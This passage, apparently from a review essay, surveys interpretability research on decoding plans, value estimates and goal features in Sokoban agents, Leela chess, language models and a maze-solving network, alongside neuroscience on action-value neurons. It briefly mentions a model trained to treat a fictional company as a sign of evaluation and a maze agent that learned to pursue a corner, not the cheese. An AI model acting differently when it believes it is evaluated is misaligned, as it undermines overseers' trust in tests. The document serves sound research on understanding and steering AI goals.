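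The agent does better if the experimenters hold it still for five steps, which gives the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded route then grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, square by square. When the route reaches the entrance, the plan changes and the agent pushes the first box out of the way. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps when it was 10 squares long and three when it was 14.

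On ordinary levels, the probes' macro F1, averaged over 1,000 episodes, also rose over the 15 rounds in all three layers. This shows that the decoded plans come to agree with what the agent eventually does. Bush and colleagues take it to mean that the plans improve, but a network that began undecided and then settled on a bad plan would produce the same curve. The corridor levels are better evidence of improvement, because the later plan solves the level and the earlier one doesn't.

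### Does the network use the plan?

To test whether the decoded plan affects the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same place and tried to make the agent take the long one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. Without interference, the agent takes the short route.

At every step, the experimenters added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at each square of the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had set off along it. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

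In the third layer, the intervention worked in 98.8% of levels with agent routes and 80.6% of levels with box routes. Adding random vectors of a similar size, as a control, worked in 27.8% and 4.1% respectively. In the first layer, the box intervention worked in 56.2% of levels, against 31.5% for the control.

In the control for agent routes, the success rate had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across the five random probes. Some random directions must have diverted the agent often, perhaps because any large disturbance along a path can make the agent leave it. The third-layer result for boxes is more convincing, even though its success rate is lower, because random disturbances almost never had the same effect.

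These experiments show that the decoded plan affects what the agent does, but they don't show why the agent normally prefers the short route. Writing "never" on a square may work much like putting a wall there, in which case the agent takes the long route because the short one seems blocked. When the team left out this part and only encouraged the long route, the intervention succeeded less often, especially for agent routes. Taufeeque and colleagues later compared probe directions like these with single channels of the network, as described below.

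Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to test whether Leela uses its information about later moves. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, ran the network on both boards, and copied the activations at one square from the changed board's run into the original's. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares in the same layer lowered them by 0.55.

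They also traced one way the information reaches the first move. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries it from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

Arghal and colleagues had less success with their language model. Patching a single layer at the positions where their probes had decoded the map and the plans did not change the model's moves. Patching changed the moves only when they patched all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or immediately before the model's answer. They have therefore not yet shown that the model uses the information their probes decode.

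Stronger evidence for planning in language models comes from poetry, where a line has to end in a particular sound. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line ending in "starving rabbit". They found activations for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed these activations, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted an unrelated word, such as "green", the model ended its line with that word.

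Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence comes from a few examples in one model that outsiders can't inspect. They looked for the same thing in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To change a planned rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they averaged a model's activations at the end of lines rhyming with each word, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single position. In most models, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had the correct one.

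The steering also changed the middle of the line. One model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model complete what remained. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words already favored that rhyme.

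### Plans that lose

To learn what a network prefers, researchers need to see the plans it rejects as well as the one it follows. Sokoban probes sometimes show both. In the first plan decoded from one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent pushes a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would stop it from getting behind the box to push it further. A longer route replaces this one within a few rounds of computation. In other levels, two decoded routes initially lead to the same target, then one of them changes to a different target.

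These examples suggest that the network checks whether plans will work. They are less informative about the agent's preferences, since almost any criterion would rule out a plan that can't succeed. Learning about preferences requires examples where the agent rejects a plan it could have carried out.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) selected 609 chess puzzles with two good lines of play, where Leela gave each line a probability of about one half. Disturbing the activations at the landing square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to start the other line. We would expect this if Leela compared the two lines, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Cruz says he can't tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

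The rejected line can even be the better one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different one. In these puzzles, a probe could still decode the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Cutting the attention connection that Jenner and colleagues had found still lowered the winning move's probability. So Leela had computed the winning line and was giving it some weight, even though it played a different move.

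Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% required a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. They altered the activations near the end of the network to make it put less weight on countering the opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This supports their explanation, but the change may have done more than remove a bias. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The change therefore seems to have made its play more aggressive overall, which helps in puzzles because they often reward sacrifices.

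Someone who had decoded only the winning line would have predicted the wrong move in these positions. Leela's value estimate, its forecast of the result, would not have corrected the prediction, because in 97% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the winning move higher than the one after the safe move. Knowing the training objective would not have helped either. Leela is trained to match the choices of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93% of the weight on average. Something other than the plan, the value estimate or the training target therefore leads Leela to choose the safe move.

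### From a plan to a criterion

Even a plan that the network follows usually fits several objectives. In ordinary Sokoban levels, the decoded box routes end on targets, as they would if the network selected plans for putting boxes on targets, for finishing the level quickly, or for reaching squares that look like targets. Similarly, "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and suits a line about a carrot. "Habit" rhymes too, so something besides the rhyme must have favoured "rabbit", but the decoded word doesn't show what.

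Bush and colleagues think their agent's search looks for feasible routes that connect boxes to targets. To test this, they removed the player from the board so that nothing could move. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels they disappeared after many steps. It also formed routes in levels with five or six boxes, although every training level had four. These results make it less likely that the network selects plans by simulating the player's moves and adding up the reward. But they may show only how the network builds plans. A network that extends arrows from boxes and targets until they meet would produce these routes without rating them.

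Other levels give mixed evidence on whether the network compares route lengths. The agent takes the shorter route when both are open from the start. In five further examples, Bush and colleagues opened a shorter route by removing a wall after the agent had formed a plan. The agent switched to the shorter route in three and kept to the longer one in two. A network that continued to compare lengths should have switched every time. The team suggests that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. If so, it prefers short routes only while forming a plan. Five examples are too few to show how often the agent fails to switch.

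A more systematic approach is to build levels in which the candidate objectives favour different plans. Suppose one route gets a box to its target in 4 pushes, but the player must first walk 10 steps to get behind it. Another takes 6 pushes and 3 steps. A network that minimizes the agent's moves should plan the second route, which takes 9 moves instead of 14, while one that minimizes the distance the box travels should plan the first. The forgotten chess puzzles work similarly, because winning requires a sacrifice that safe play would avoid.

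The experimenter could learn something from such levels just by watching the agent. A probe also shows plans that the agent forms but then drops in favor of others, and what the agent was heading for if it gets stuck. But the probe was trained only on ordinary levels and might be inaccurate on unusual ones, so the experimenter should check that its predictions match the agent's moves on those levels too, and that the interventions still work there.

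Even then, a plan may reflect a mistaken belief. Suppose a probe decoded a plan to fetch the useless key before Arghal and colleagues' language model moved. That would show that the detour was deliberate, but not whether the model valued the key or expected to need it. If another probe, trained to locate doors, found one in the model's internal map of a grid that had none, the mistaken belief would be enough to explain the detour.

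## Reading value estimates with probes

A value estimate might show why an agent prefers its chosen plan to another. If a network scores its plans by expected return, decoding those scores would reveal its search criterion. Even a single estimate for the current state should rise when things go well by the network's own standard and fall when they go badly.

An activation that tracks a model's progress isn't necessarily the criterion its search optimizes. Suppose an activation rises as a language model gets closer to solving a maths problem. It could be a score the model uses to choose between approaches, its confidence that it will succeed at whatever task it is given, or a forecast of the grader's mark. On ordinary problems, all three rise and fall together. If the model represents the answer key as wrong, a forecast of the mark should be low for the correct answer, while confidence in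 that answer should stay high. Only an intervention could show whether the model uses the activation to choose between approaches.

### Choosing without values

An agent can choose well without estimating the value of anything. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start from an equation for an idealized agent:

log π(a) = (Q(a) - V)/τ

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, Q(a) is its action value (the expected return after taking it), V is the value of the current state, and τ sets how random the choice is. The equation gives a reason to look for value information in any capable policy, but it contains only the difference between Q and V. In the two-route level, the action values are 10.3 and 9.7, and an agent with values of 110.3 and 109.7 would behave the same way. A policy network has to get the difference of 0.6 right, but it can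 do so without representing either action value.

The network doesn't even have to represent the difference as an amount of reward. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated a learner that repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which pays off with some probability. The learner keeps a single number, W, and takes the first action with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(-W)). After each choice, W changes by

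ΔW = 0.17(2R - 1)(a - P)

where R is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. When P is 0.5, a rewarded choice of the first action raises W by 0.085, and an unrewarded one lowers it by 0.085. The learner came to prefer the better action, and switched when the payoffs changed. Yet W is only a tendency to act, and doesn't estimate the reward from either action.

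An actor-critic agent contains a value estimate, but its moves don't necessarily depend on it. In the Sokoban DRC, the activations that encode the plans also serve partly as a value estimate, as described later.

Even so, policies often contain information about value. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a linear probe estimated expected reward from the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, combined with measures of the model's uncertainty. The correlation was 0.83, and none of the nonlinear probes exceeded it. Researchers can therefore look for value information in a policy as well as in a critic, but the correlation doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

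### Opposite values in Pong

In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried to find a value estimate using a probe trained without value labels. They trained agents to play Pong against each other with an actor-critic method, and mostly studied one agent with separate networks for its policy and its value estimate.

Pong is a zero-sum game, so a position worth 0.4 to one player is worth -0.4 to the other. At each moment of a game, the team recorded the screen from both players' points of view and ran both versions through the network. They then trained a linear probe with a loss that had two terms. The consistency term penalized readings for the two players that didn't sum to zero. A probe that always output zero would satisfy this term perfectly, so the other term penalized readings close to zero. The approach adapts contrast-consistent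 search, which was first used to find a language model's beliefs by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The probe had some success in the late layers of the value network, where success is easiest because the network outputs the value. In the policy network, the probe instead picked up which side the ball was on, or which side it was approaching.

Both features satisfy the loss just as well as a value would. For example, if the probe reads +1 when the ball is on the player's own side, it reads -1 from the opponent's point of view, so the two readings cancel out and neither is near zero. Changing the weight of the second term didn't help much, as one would expect, since the ball's position satisfies both terms. Dumas and colleagues also tried to remove the two features by normalizing the activations, but never tested this thoroughly.

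As a comparison, they trained supervised probes to predict the value network's output, and these could read values from the policy network. This doesn't show that the policy network has its own value estimate, because a probe could predict the value network's output partly from the ball's position. They didn't measure how closely any of the probes matched the agent's value estimates or actual returns. The agent was also a poor subject, because it rated most positions as even until the ball had passed a player.

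One reader suggested testing the probes on artificial positions in which the paddle misses the ball by a growing distance. A value estimate should drop once the paddle can no longer reach the ball, even though the ball stays on the same side and keeps moving in the same direction.

### Supplying the reward

Few tasks have an opponent with exactly opposite values. For other tasks, Dumas and colleagues posted notes in reply to a reader, written by Robert Klassert, a member of the team. The notes propose training the probe v to minimize the squared temporal-difference error,

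[v(s) - (r + γv(s'))]²

where r is the reward that the agent receives on moving from state s to state s'. The error is zero on average when v satisfies the Bellman equation, so a probe with a low loss behaves like a value function. A simpler version fits the probe directly to the returns that followed each state. If rewards are rare, a probe that always reads zero does well on either version, so the notes add a term that favours readings with a large variance.

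The reader replied that using the true reward seemed like "cheating". The objection is sound if the aim is to discover the agent's objective, because the experimenter's choice of r determines what the probe is trained to predict. Someone could set r to 1 whenever the ball hits the top wall, and the probe would learn to forecast those bounces as well as the activations allow. A good fit would show that the activations contain the information needed to forecast the bounces, but it would not show that the agent wants them. Deriving a reward from a decoded value instead has the weakness described earlier, that almost any quantity yields some reward.

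Klassert's notes also contain a loss term that needs no reward. It compares the agent with noisier versions of itself, which should do worse by the agent's own standard, and requires the agent's value to be at least as high as theirs in every state. This assumes that the agent pursues its objective well. A probe can also meet the requirement without measuring anything, for example by reading 0.5 everywhere for the agent and 0 everywhere for the noisy versions.

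### Learning from rewards in a prompt

Experimenters can also study value estimates in language models by giving them a new reward in the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a small game. In each round, Llama went left or right to reach one of two states, then left or right again to receive a reward. The researchers told it in the prompt to maximize reward, but not where the rewards were. Over 100 runs of 30 rounds each, Llama did much better than chance and often found the best policy.

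The team compared its choices with those of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q for each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γ max Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)

and moves Q(s, a) a little in that direction. If an action's estimate is 5 and it leads, without an immediate reward, to a state whose best action has an estimate of 8, the error is 3 without discounting. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards, and far better than a model that just repeated frequent actions.

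To find these quantities in Llama, the team trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a larger set. One feature in block 34 of Llama's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Since this was the best match among many features, some of the correlation could be luck. Intervening on the feature gave better evidence. Setting it to zero made Llama's play worse and less like Q-learning, while removing an uncorrelated feature didn't make it less like Q-learning. Forcing the feature to a negative value also weakened the correlation between later features and the action values.

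So Llama probably uses something like a value estimate to choose its moves in this game. But the prompt supplied the standard behind that estimate. Llama's training only required it to predict the next word, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model has any objective that lasts beyond the conversation.

Demircan and colleagues gave Llama records of Q-learning agents crossing a 5×5 grid and had it predict the agents' moves. Llama predicted the same moves less accurately when the records contained random rewards, so it was using the rewards. Its features tracked the agents' action values, and removing four features that correlated with the agents' temporal-difference errors made its predictions worse. A researcher who found these features without knowing the task might have thought they represented Llama's own preferences rather than the agents' values.

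Similar error signals also appeared in a task without rewards, in which Llama learned which nodes of a graph tend to follow one another. Temporal-difference learning can forecast any quantity that accumulates over time, such as visits to a node, so a temporal-difference signal isn't necessarily about reward.

### Neurons that predict a correct answer

Xu and colleagues looked for value estimates in language models solving problems. They trained a small nonlinear probe with a temporal-difference loss, using a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then removed the activations that the probe weighted least, and found that fewer than 1% of a layer's activations, which they named value neurons, were enough to predict success.

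The probe's predictions were modestly accurate. Their AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen question the model will answer correctly above one it will get wrong, with 0.5 being chance. Before the models had written anything, the average AUC across four models and two benchmarks was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length predicted correctness better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. The neurons may therefore partly reflect how hard a question looks.

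In a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, setting the value neurons in one layer to zero cut accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%, depending on the layer. Removing the same number of random neurons never took accuracy below 73%. Removing the value neurons affected factual recall much less, with accuracy rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one benchmark and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

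Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons are specifically related to reward, but call the evidence preliminary. The neurons may have large activations that the rest of the network depends on, and retraining the probe might select different ones. An error can also do more damage in a long calculation than in a short factual answer. If the neurons only held a value estimate, removing them should make the model persist with bad approaches or misjudge its chances, but an accuracy of 1.2% looks more like a loss of the ability to do maths.

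The team also trained probes to detect sudden changes in the chance of success. They called the neurons associated with these changes dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. They had a model write four candidates for each paragraph of a solution and kept the one that the probe scored highest. This solved an average of 72.3% of the problems across three models, compared with 66.1% when they kept a random candidate. The probe's score was the criterion for this search, which the researchers had built around the model.

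The probes' labels came from benchmark answer keys, which are nearly always right, so we can't tell whether the probes read the model's confidence that an answer is correct or its prediction that the grader will accept it. The results also don't show that the model uses either one to rank approaches.

### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) came closer to separating these possibilities in *The Value Axis*. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or -1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph the player wrote after working out the criterion, averaged Qwen3-8B's activations over the words after the dash, and subtracted the average over the words before it. They call the resulting direction in the activations the value axis.

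The words after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so the axis might partly measure position. It also distinguishes the two groups of words for new criteria, with an AUC above 0.95, but this doesn't rule out an effect of position. Results from other tasks are more convincing. On competition maths problems, activations were higher on the axis when Qwen's confidence in its answer was high, and they dropped just before it changed its approach. They were also usually higher for working code than for the same code with its lines shuffled.

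Adding the axis to the activations made Qwen less likely to reverse course with words like "Wait" and more likely to say that its answer would be correct. When the researchers asked whether the answer would be incorrect, adding the axis made "yes" less likely, so the axis doesn't just promote the word "yes". Adding it also made Qwen write shorter programs with fewer comments. Subtracting it had the opposite effects.

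The axis therefore influences whether Qwen persists with an approach. A search needs a signal like this to decide when to give up on a candidate, but it could use the same signal whatever it was searching for. The axis did poorly at tracking how Qwen chooses between candidates. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. After training, the copies picked it 88% of the time, up from 27%, but the axis ranked it above the other options in only 36% of trials, up from 21%. If that ranking determined the choices, the 88% and 36% figures should have been much closer.

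They also raised the value of one option in the user's list to see if the original Qwen would choose it more often, and it didn't. They built a related direction by comparing paragraphs written before and after the player first received positive feedback. Adding this direction to an option raised the rate at which Qwen chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%. The researchers think this direction represents how likely something is to earn the user's approval, which would make it a forecast of a grader's judgment, while the value axis represents Qwen's confidence in what it is doing.

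The value axis still does not clearly separate confidence from expected reward. In one test, the team built a value axis for a larger model that other researchers had trained to treat any mention of a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign of an evaluation. Prompts that mentioned the company scored higher on the axis. The model might expect more reward during evaluations, or it might have a clearer idea of what counts as success in them.

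*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes a similar direction, found by rewarding and punishing models in a maze whose symbols had no emotional meaning. Pushing activations towards the end associated with punishment made models refuse requests, express uncertainty and repeatedly change course on unrelated tasks. The same happened in models that hadn't trained on the maze, which suggests that training used an existing estimate of how well things were going relative to the model's goals. Such an estimate would be high for success at any goal, so researchers would have to vary the outcomes and see which ones raise it to learn what the goals are.

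### When the action contradicts the value

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, decoded a value for each available action in two Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B, then compared the resulting ranking with the model's choice. In a 5×5 grid that the models could only partly see, the value of a move was the negative of the remaining distance to the goal on the map so far. In a simulated online shop, the value of clicking on a product was the average final score over 40 continuations.

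In the grid, the model chose a worse move while the probe identified the best one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The opposite happened in less than 2%. In the shop, the model clicked on the worse product while the probe favoured the better one in 40% to 44% of cases, and the opposite happened in 8% to 13%. Leela similarly showed a late preference for safe chess moves that often contradicted its own value estimate.

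The researchers conclude that the models represent values but don't reliably use them. The models may instead choose by a standard the researchers didn't measure, since "better" here means closer to a goal the researchers set. Either way, someone who treated the decoded values as the search criterion would often have predicted the wrong action.

Interventions supported this. When Luo and colleagues shifted the activations along the probe's own direction by the calibrated amount, the models' preferences hardly changed. An edit learned from how activations differ between situations with different values worked better. Applying it during play raised the share of grids that the models solved from 14% to 30%, from 58% to 64% and from 59% to 68%.

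This edit may have changed more than the value, though. For the grid, the team learned the edit by comparing prompts in which a certain square was blocked with prompts in which it was free. Adding the difference could make the model act as if a wall were in the way, which would change its beliefs but not its preferences. The controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the legal move that the probe scored highest, which may explain part of the improvement.

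### Features that pass for value

The ball's position in Pong is one of many features that correlate with value. Elapsed time is another, because an agent that usually succeeds gets closer to its reward with every step. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of robot policies, controls for time by comparing pairs of moments from the same task with the same elapsed time. A probe that only measured time couldn't rank them. In Sokoban, the paired boards should also have the same number of boxes on targets.

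Even a genuine value estimate depends on both what the agent wants and what it expects. A certain reward of 1 and a 50% chance of a reward of 2 both have a value of 1. When Jiang and colleagues ranked real user prompts on the value axis, questions about whether Taiwan is part of China were among the lowest. Qwen might have a standard that any answer would violate, or it might expect to answer badly. An experimenter can only separate wants from expectations by varying the outcomes and their likelihood independently. The reader who objected to supplying the true reward in Pong made a similar point, that modelling what a system wants may require modelling what it believes.

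The decoded preference may also belong to someone other than the agent. Wichers (2020) deliberately demonstrated this in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, using a game in which an agent earns reward by collecting apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human becomes angry and starts taking them back. The agent can scare the human away with an electric fence, but the fence reduces the agent's reward while it is on, so the best strategy is to switch it on just before the human gets angry.

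Wichers trained classifiers on 50 examples to tell whether the human in the game was content, as opposed to angry or scared away. A classifier that used the agent's activations had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.80 for one that used the image of the game. In a setup where the agent lost nothing when the human took apples, it had no reason to track the human's mood, and the AUC from its activations was only 0.79. So training made the network represent the human's preferences because they affected its reward.

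A single activation predicted the human's state with an AUC of 0.88, compared with only 0.79 for the agent's action values. The agent used the information about the human's state to time the fence. Someone searching the network for a preference might well have found that activation and wrongly concluded that the agent wanted the human to be content.

### Action values in the brain

Neuroscientists have faced the same problems for longer. Many studies have reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action values. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions whose chances of reward change every few dozen trials. The researchers fit a Q-learning model to the animal's choices, calculate the two action values for every trial, and look for neurons whose firing correlates with exactly one of them. By this method, 12% to 40% of striatal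 neurons seemed to represent an action value.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the method to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. It classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, the same share as for simulated neurons that did represent action values. It also classified 23% of neurons recorded from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats as action-value neurons, even though the action values came from an unrelated simulation. Two slowly changing quantities often correlate by chance. Standard significance tests underestimate how often this happens because they treat each trial as independent, and adding more trials doesn't correct the error.

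Neurons that represent a policy can also be misclassified as value neurons. The researchers simulated neurons that fired in proportion to the choice probability P of the learner described earlier, which calculates no values. P correlates positively with one of the fitted action values and negatively with the other. Firing is noisy, so often only one of these correlations was significant, and the method therefore classified 38% of the neurons as action-value neurons.

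To deal with slow drift, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed checking whether a neuron correlates more strongly with the action values from its own session than with those from other sessions. In one set of rat recordings, this test reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* that this test may be too strict. Sessions often follow a similar schedule, so their action values correlate with one another, and the test may miss a real action-value neuron. They instead compared their recordings with artificial ones that had the same slow fluctuations at random times. Action-value signals remained in all but one of the rat brain areas they examined. Some signals, including some in the striatum, remained even under the stricter test. Many of the neurons also responded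 to the sum of the action values or the difference between them, so few represented an action value alone.

*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* adds causal evidence that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice is enough to create action-value signals in parts of the striatum. This helps explain where the signals come from, but the mice might still use some other signal to choose. *Do Retinal Neurons Also Represent Somatosensory Inputs* argues more generally that neurons' responses aren't enough to determine what the neurons do.

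Researchers can use similar checks on artificial networks. To rule out slow drift, they can pair the activations from one level with the values from another and see how often the correlation is just as strong. To separate values from a policy, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest testing each neuron against the sum and the difference of the two action values. If the two values vary by the same amount across trials, the sum and difference are uncorrelated, so a policy neuron should respond only to the difference and an action-value neuron to both. In their simulations, 32% of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of drifting neurons.

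In the two-route Sokoban level, making both routes 10 steps longer would lower the action values from 10.3 and 9.7 to 9.3 and 8.7 but keep the difference at 0.6. An activation that represents the value of the short route should change, while one that represents only the agent's tendency to take it should stay the same.

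## Changing goal features and watching behaviour

To find out what an agent is heading for, researchers can change a goal feature, an activation pattern thought to represent the agent's destination, and see where the agent goes. This is more direct than using a value estimate, which doesn't show the destination.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposed this kind of edit as a way to make an AI system safe, and called it retargeting the search. Engineers would find the system's internal concept of what people want it to pursue, find its internal search, and set the search's target to that concept. The proposal assumes that the system has such a concept and that its search can accept different targets. Researchers can use the same kind of edit to test whether an activation pattern is a goal feature.

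### The retargeting test

Suppose an agent always walks to the door of a maze, and one activation pattern seems to encode the door's position. The experimenter first moves the door, leaving the walls unchanged, to check that the pattern changes too. The experimenter then works out what the pattern would be if the door were at a chosen empty square, and writes that pattern into the network at every step. If the pattern stores the agent's destination, the agent should walk to the empty square.

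One arrival at the new target proves little, because the agent might have gone that way anyway, or the edit might only make it turn right more often. The experimenter should therefore start the agent from squares that call for different moves. An agent to the left of the target has to go right, one to the right has to go left, and one behind a wall may first have to walk away from the target. An edit that only favours one direction won't get the agent to the target from all of these squares.

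Researchers can judge the result against two baselines. Random edits of the same size show how often an arbitrary disturbance would send the agent to the new square. Moving the real door to that square shows how reliably the agent gets there without an edit.

If the agent passes, the pattern influences where it goes, and the rest of the network can find routes to places the experimenter chooses. The test doesn't show why the agent was heading for the door. The pattern may only encode the target's location, while the criterion for choosing that target is in the weights.

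Failure is harder to interpret, because a network could have a goal and still fail the test if its heuristics are specific to that goal. One reader of Wentworth's proposal objected that fast searches rely on such heuristics. If someone retargeted the chess engine Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible, its tables of won endgames would be useless. Another reader had made a similar argument, and Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives a straight-line estimate of the distance to any destination.

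A search may also break its problem into subproblems and set a temporary target for each. Wentworth would retarget only the outermost search, but an experimenter might overwrite a temporary target by mistake. If the agent reaches the new square and then carries on to the door, the edit probably changed only a subgoal.

Sokoban is a poor setting for this test. Bush and colleagues' interventions made the agent take a different route to the same place, and *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes retargeting as infeasible in that environment. The same paper reports that in Craftax, steering with probe directions failed to retarget an agent but transplanting weights succeeded, as described later. The most detailed evidence comes from mazes.

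### Cheese in the top-right corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network, trained by another group, that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and it receives a picture of the maze at every step. During training, reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5×5 block of squares.

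An agent that headed for the cheese and one that headed for the top-right corner would therefore have behaved similarly in training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the trained agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes passes it on the way to the corner.

The team had described the experiments earlier in a blog post with the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). In the discussion below the post, Turner pointed out that going to the corner wouldn't have earned the full reward in training, because the agent still had to find the cheese within the block. So the network seems to have learned a tendency that wouldn't have maximized reward by itself.

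The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. In many mazes the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at one square, which the team calls the decision square. For the blog post, they fitted a logistic regression on four distances in 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. It predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese, and was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for always predicting that it would. For the paper, they dropped one distance whose effect changed sign between analyses and used a different set of mazes. The accuracy there was 82.4%, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese.

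The agent is more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese is near the corner, few steps from the decision square, or close to the decision square in a straight line. An efficient route-finder would ignore straight-line distance, so Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is weak because straight-line distance and the number of steps have a correlation of 0.89, and leaving out straight-line distance lowers prediction accuracy only to 81.7%, compared with 75.9% when the distance from the cheese to the corner is left out.

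Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues. But the regression is also compatible with a single criterion that scores each place by how near it is to the cheese and to the corner. To learn more, they looked inside the network.

### Moving and hiding the cheese inside the network

The activations about halfway through the network form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. The team looked through the channels and found 11 with positive values around the position of the cheese.

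To test whether these channels matter only because they track the cheese, the team ran the network on a second maze and copied the 11 channels' values into its run on the first. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly through the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information.

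The difference is smaller when averaged over all the squares of a maze. Copying the cheese channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the action probabilities by 0.88% on average, compared with 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The team had expected a larger difference for the cheese channels, but an average over every square could hide large changes at a few important ones.

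The retargeting edit set a single number in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position for a chosen square. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Another version set one number in each of the 11 channels to +1.0.

They measured success by the probability of each correct step on the direct path to the target. If the path has t steps, the score is

[π(a₀) × π(a₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

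where π(a₀) is the probability of the first correct action, and so on. Averaged over all the open squares in 13×13 mazes, the score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for the edit to all 11 channels.

These scores are average per-step probabilities rather than success rates. If a target is ten steps away and has a score of 0.647, the agent walks straight to it only 0.647¹⁰ ≈ 1.3% of the time. A score of 0.695 raises this to 2.6%. The agent could still arrive after a wrong turn. Scores also varied a lot around the average, and squares near the path from the start to the top-right corner were much easier to target than squares far from it. But at every distance from this path, the edits raised the score above the unedited agent's.

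Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The network must therefore use some information about the cheese that the edits didn't change.

The team also tried to make the agent ignore the cheese. With the agent at its starting square, they ran the network with and without cheese in the maze and recorded the difference in all 32,768 activations at that layer. They called this difference the cheese vector and subtracted it at every step. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of a similar size made its movements somewhat incoherent instead. Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect.

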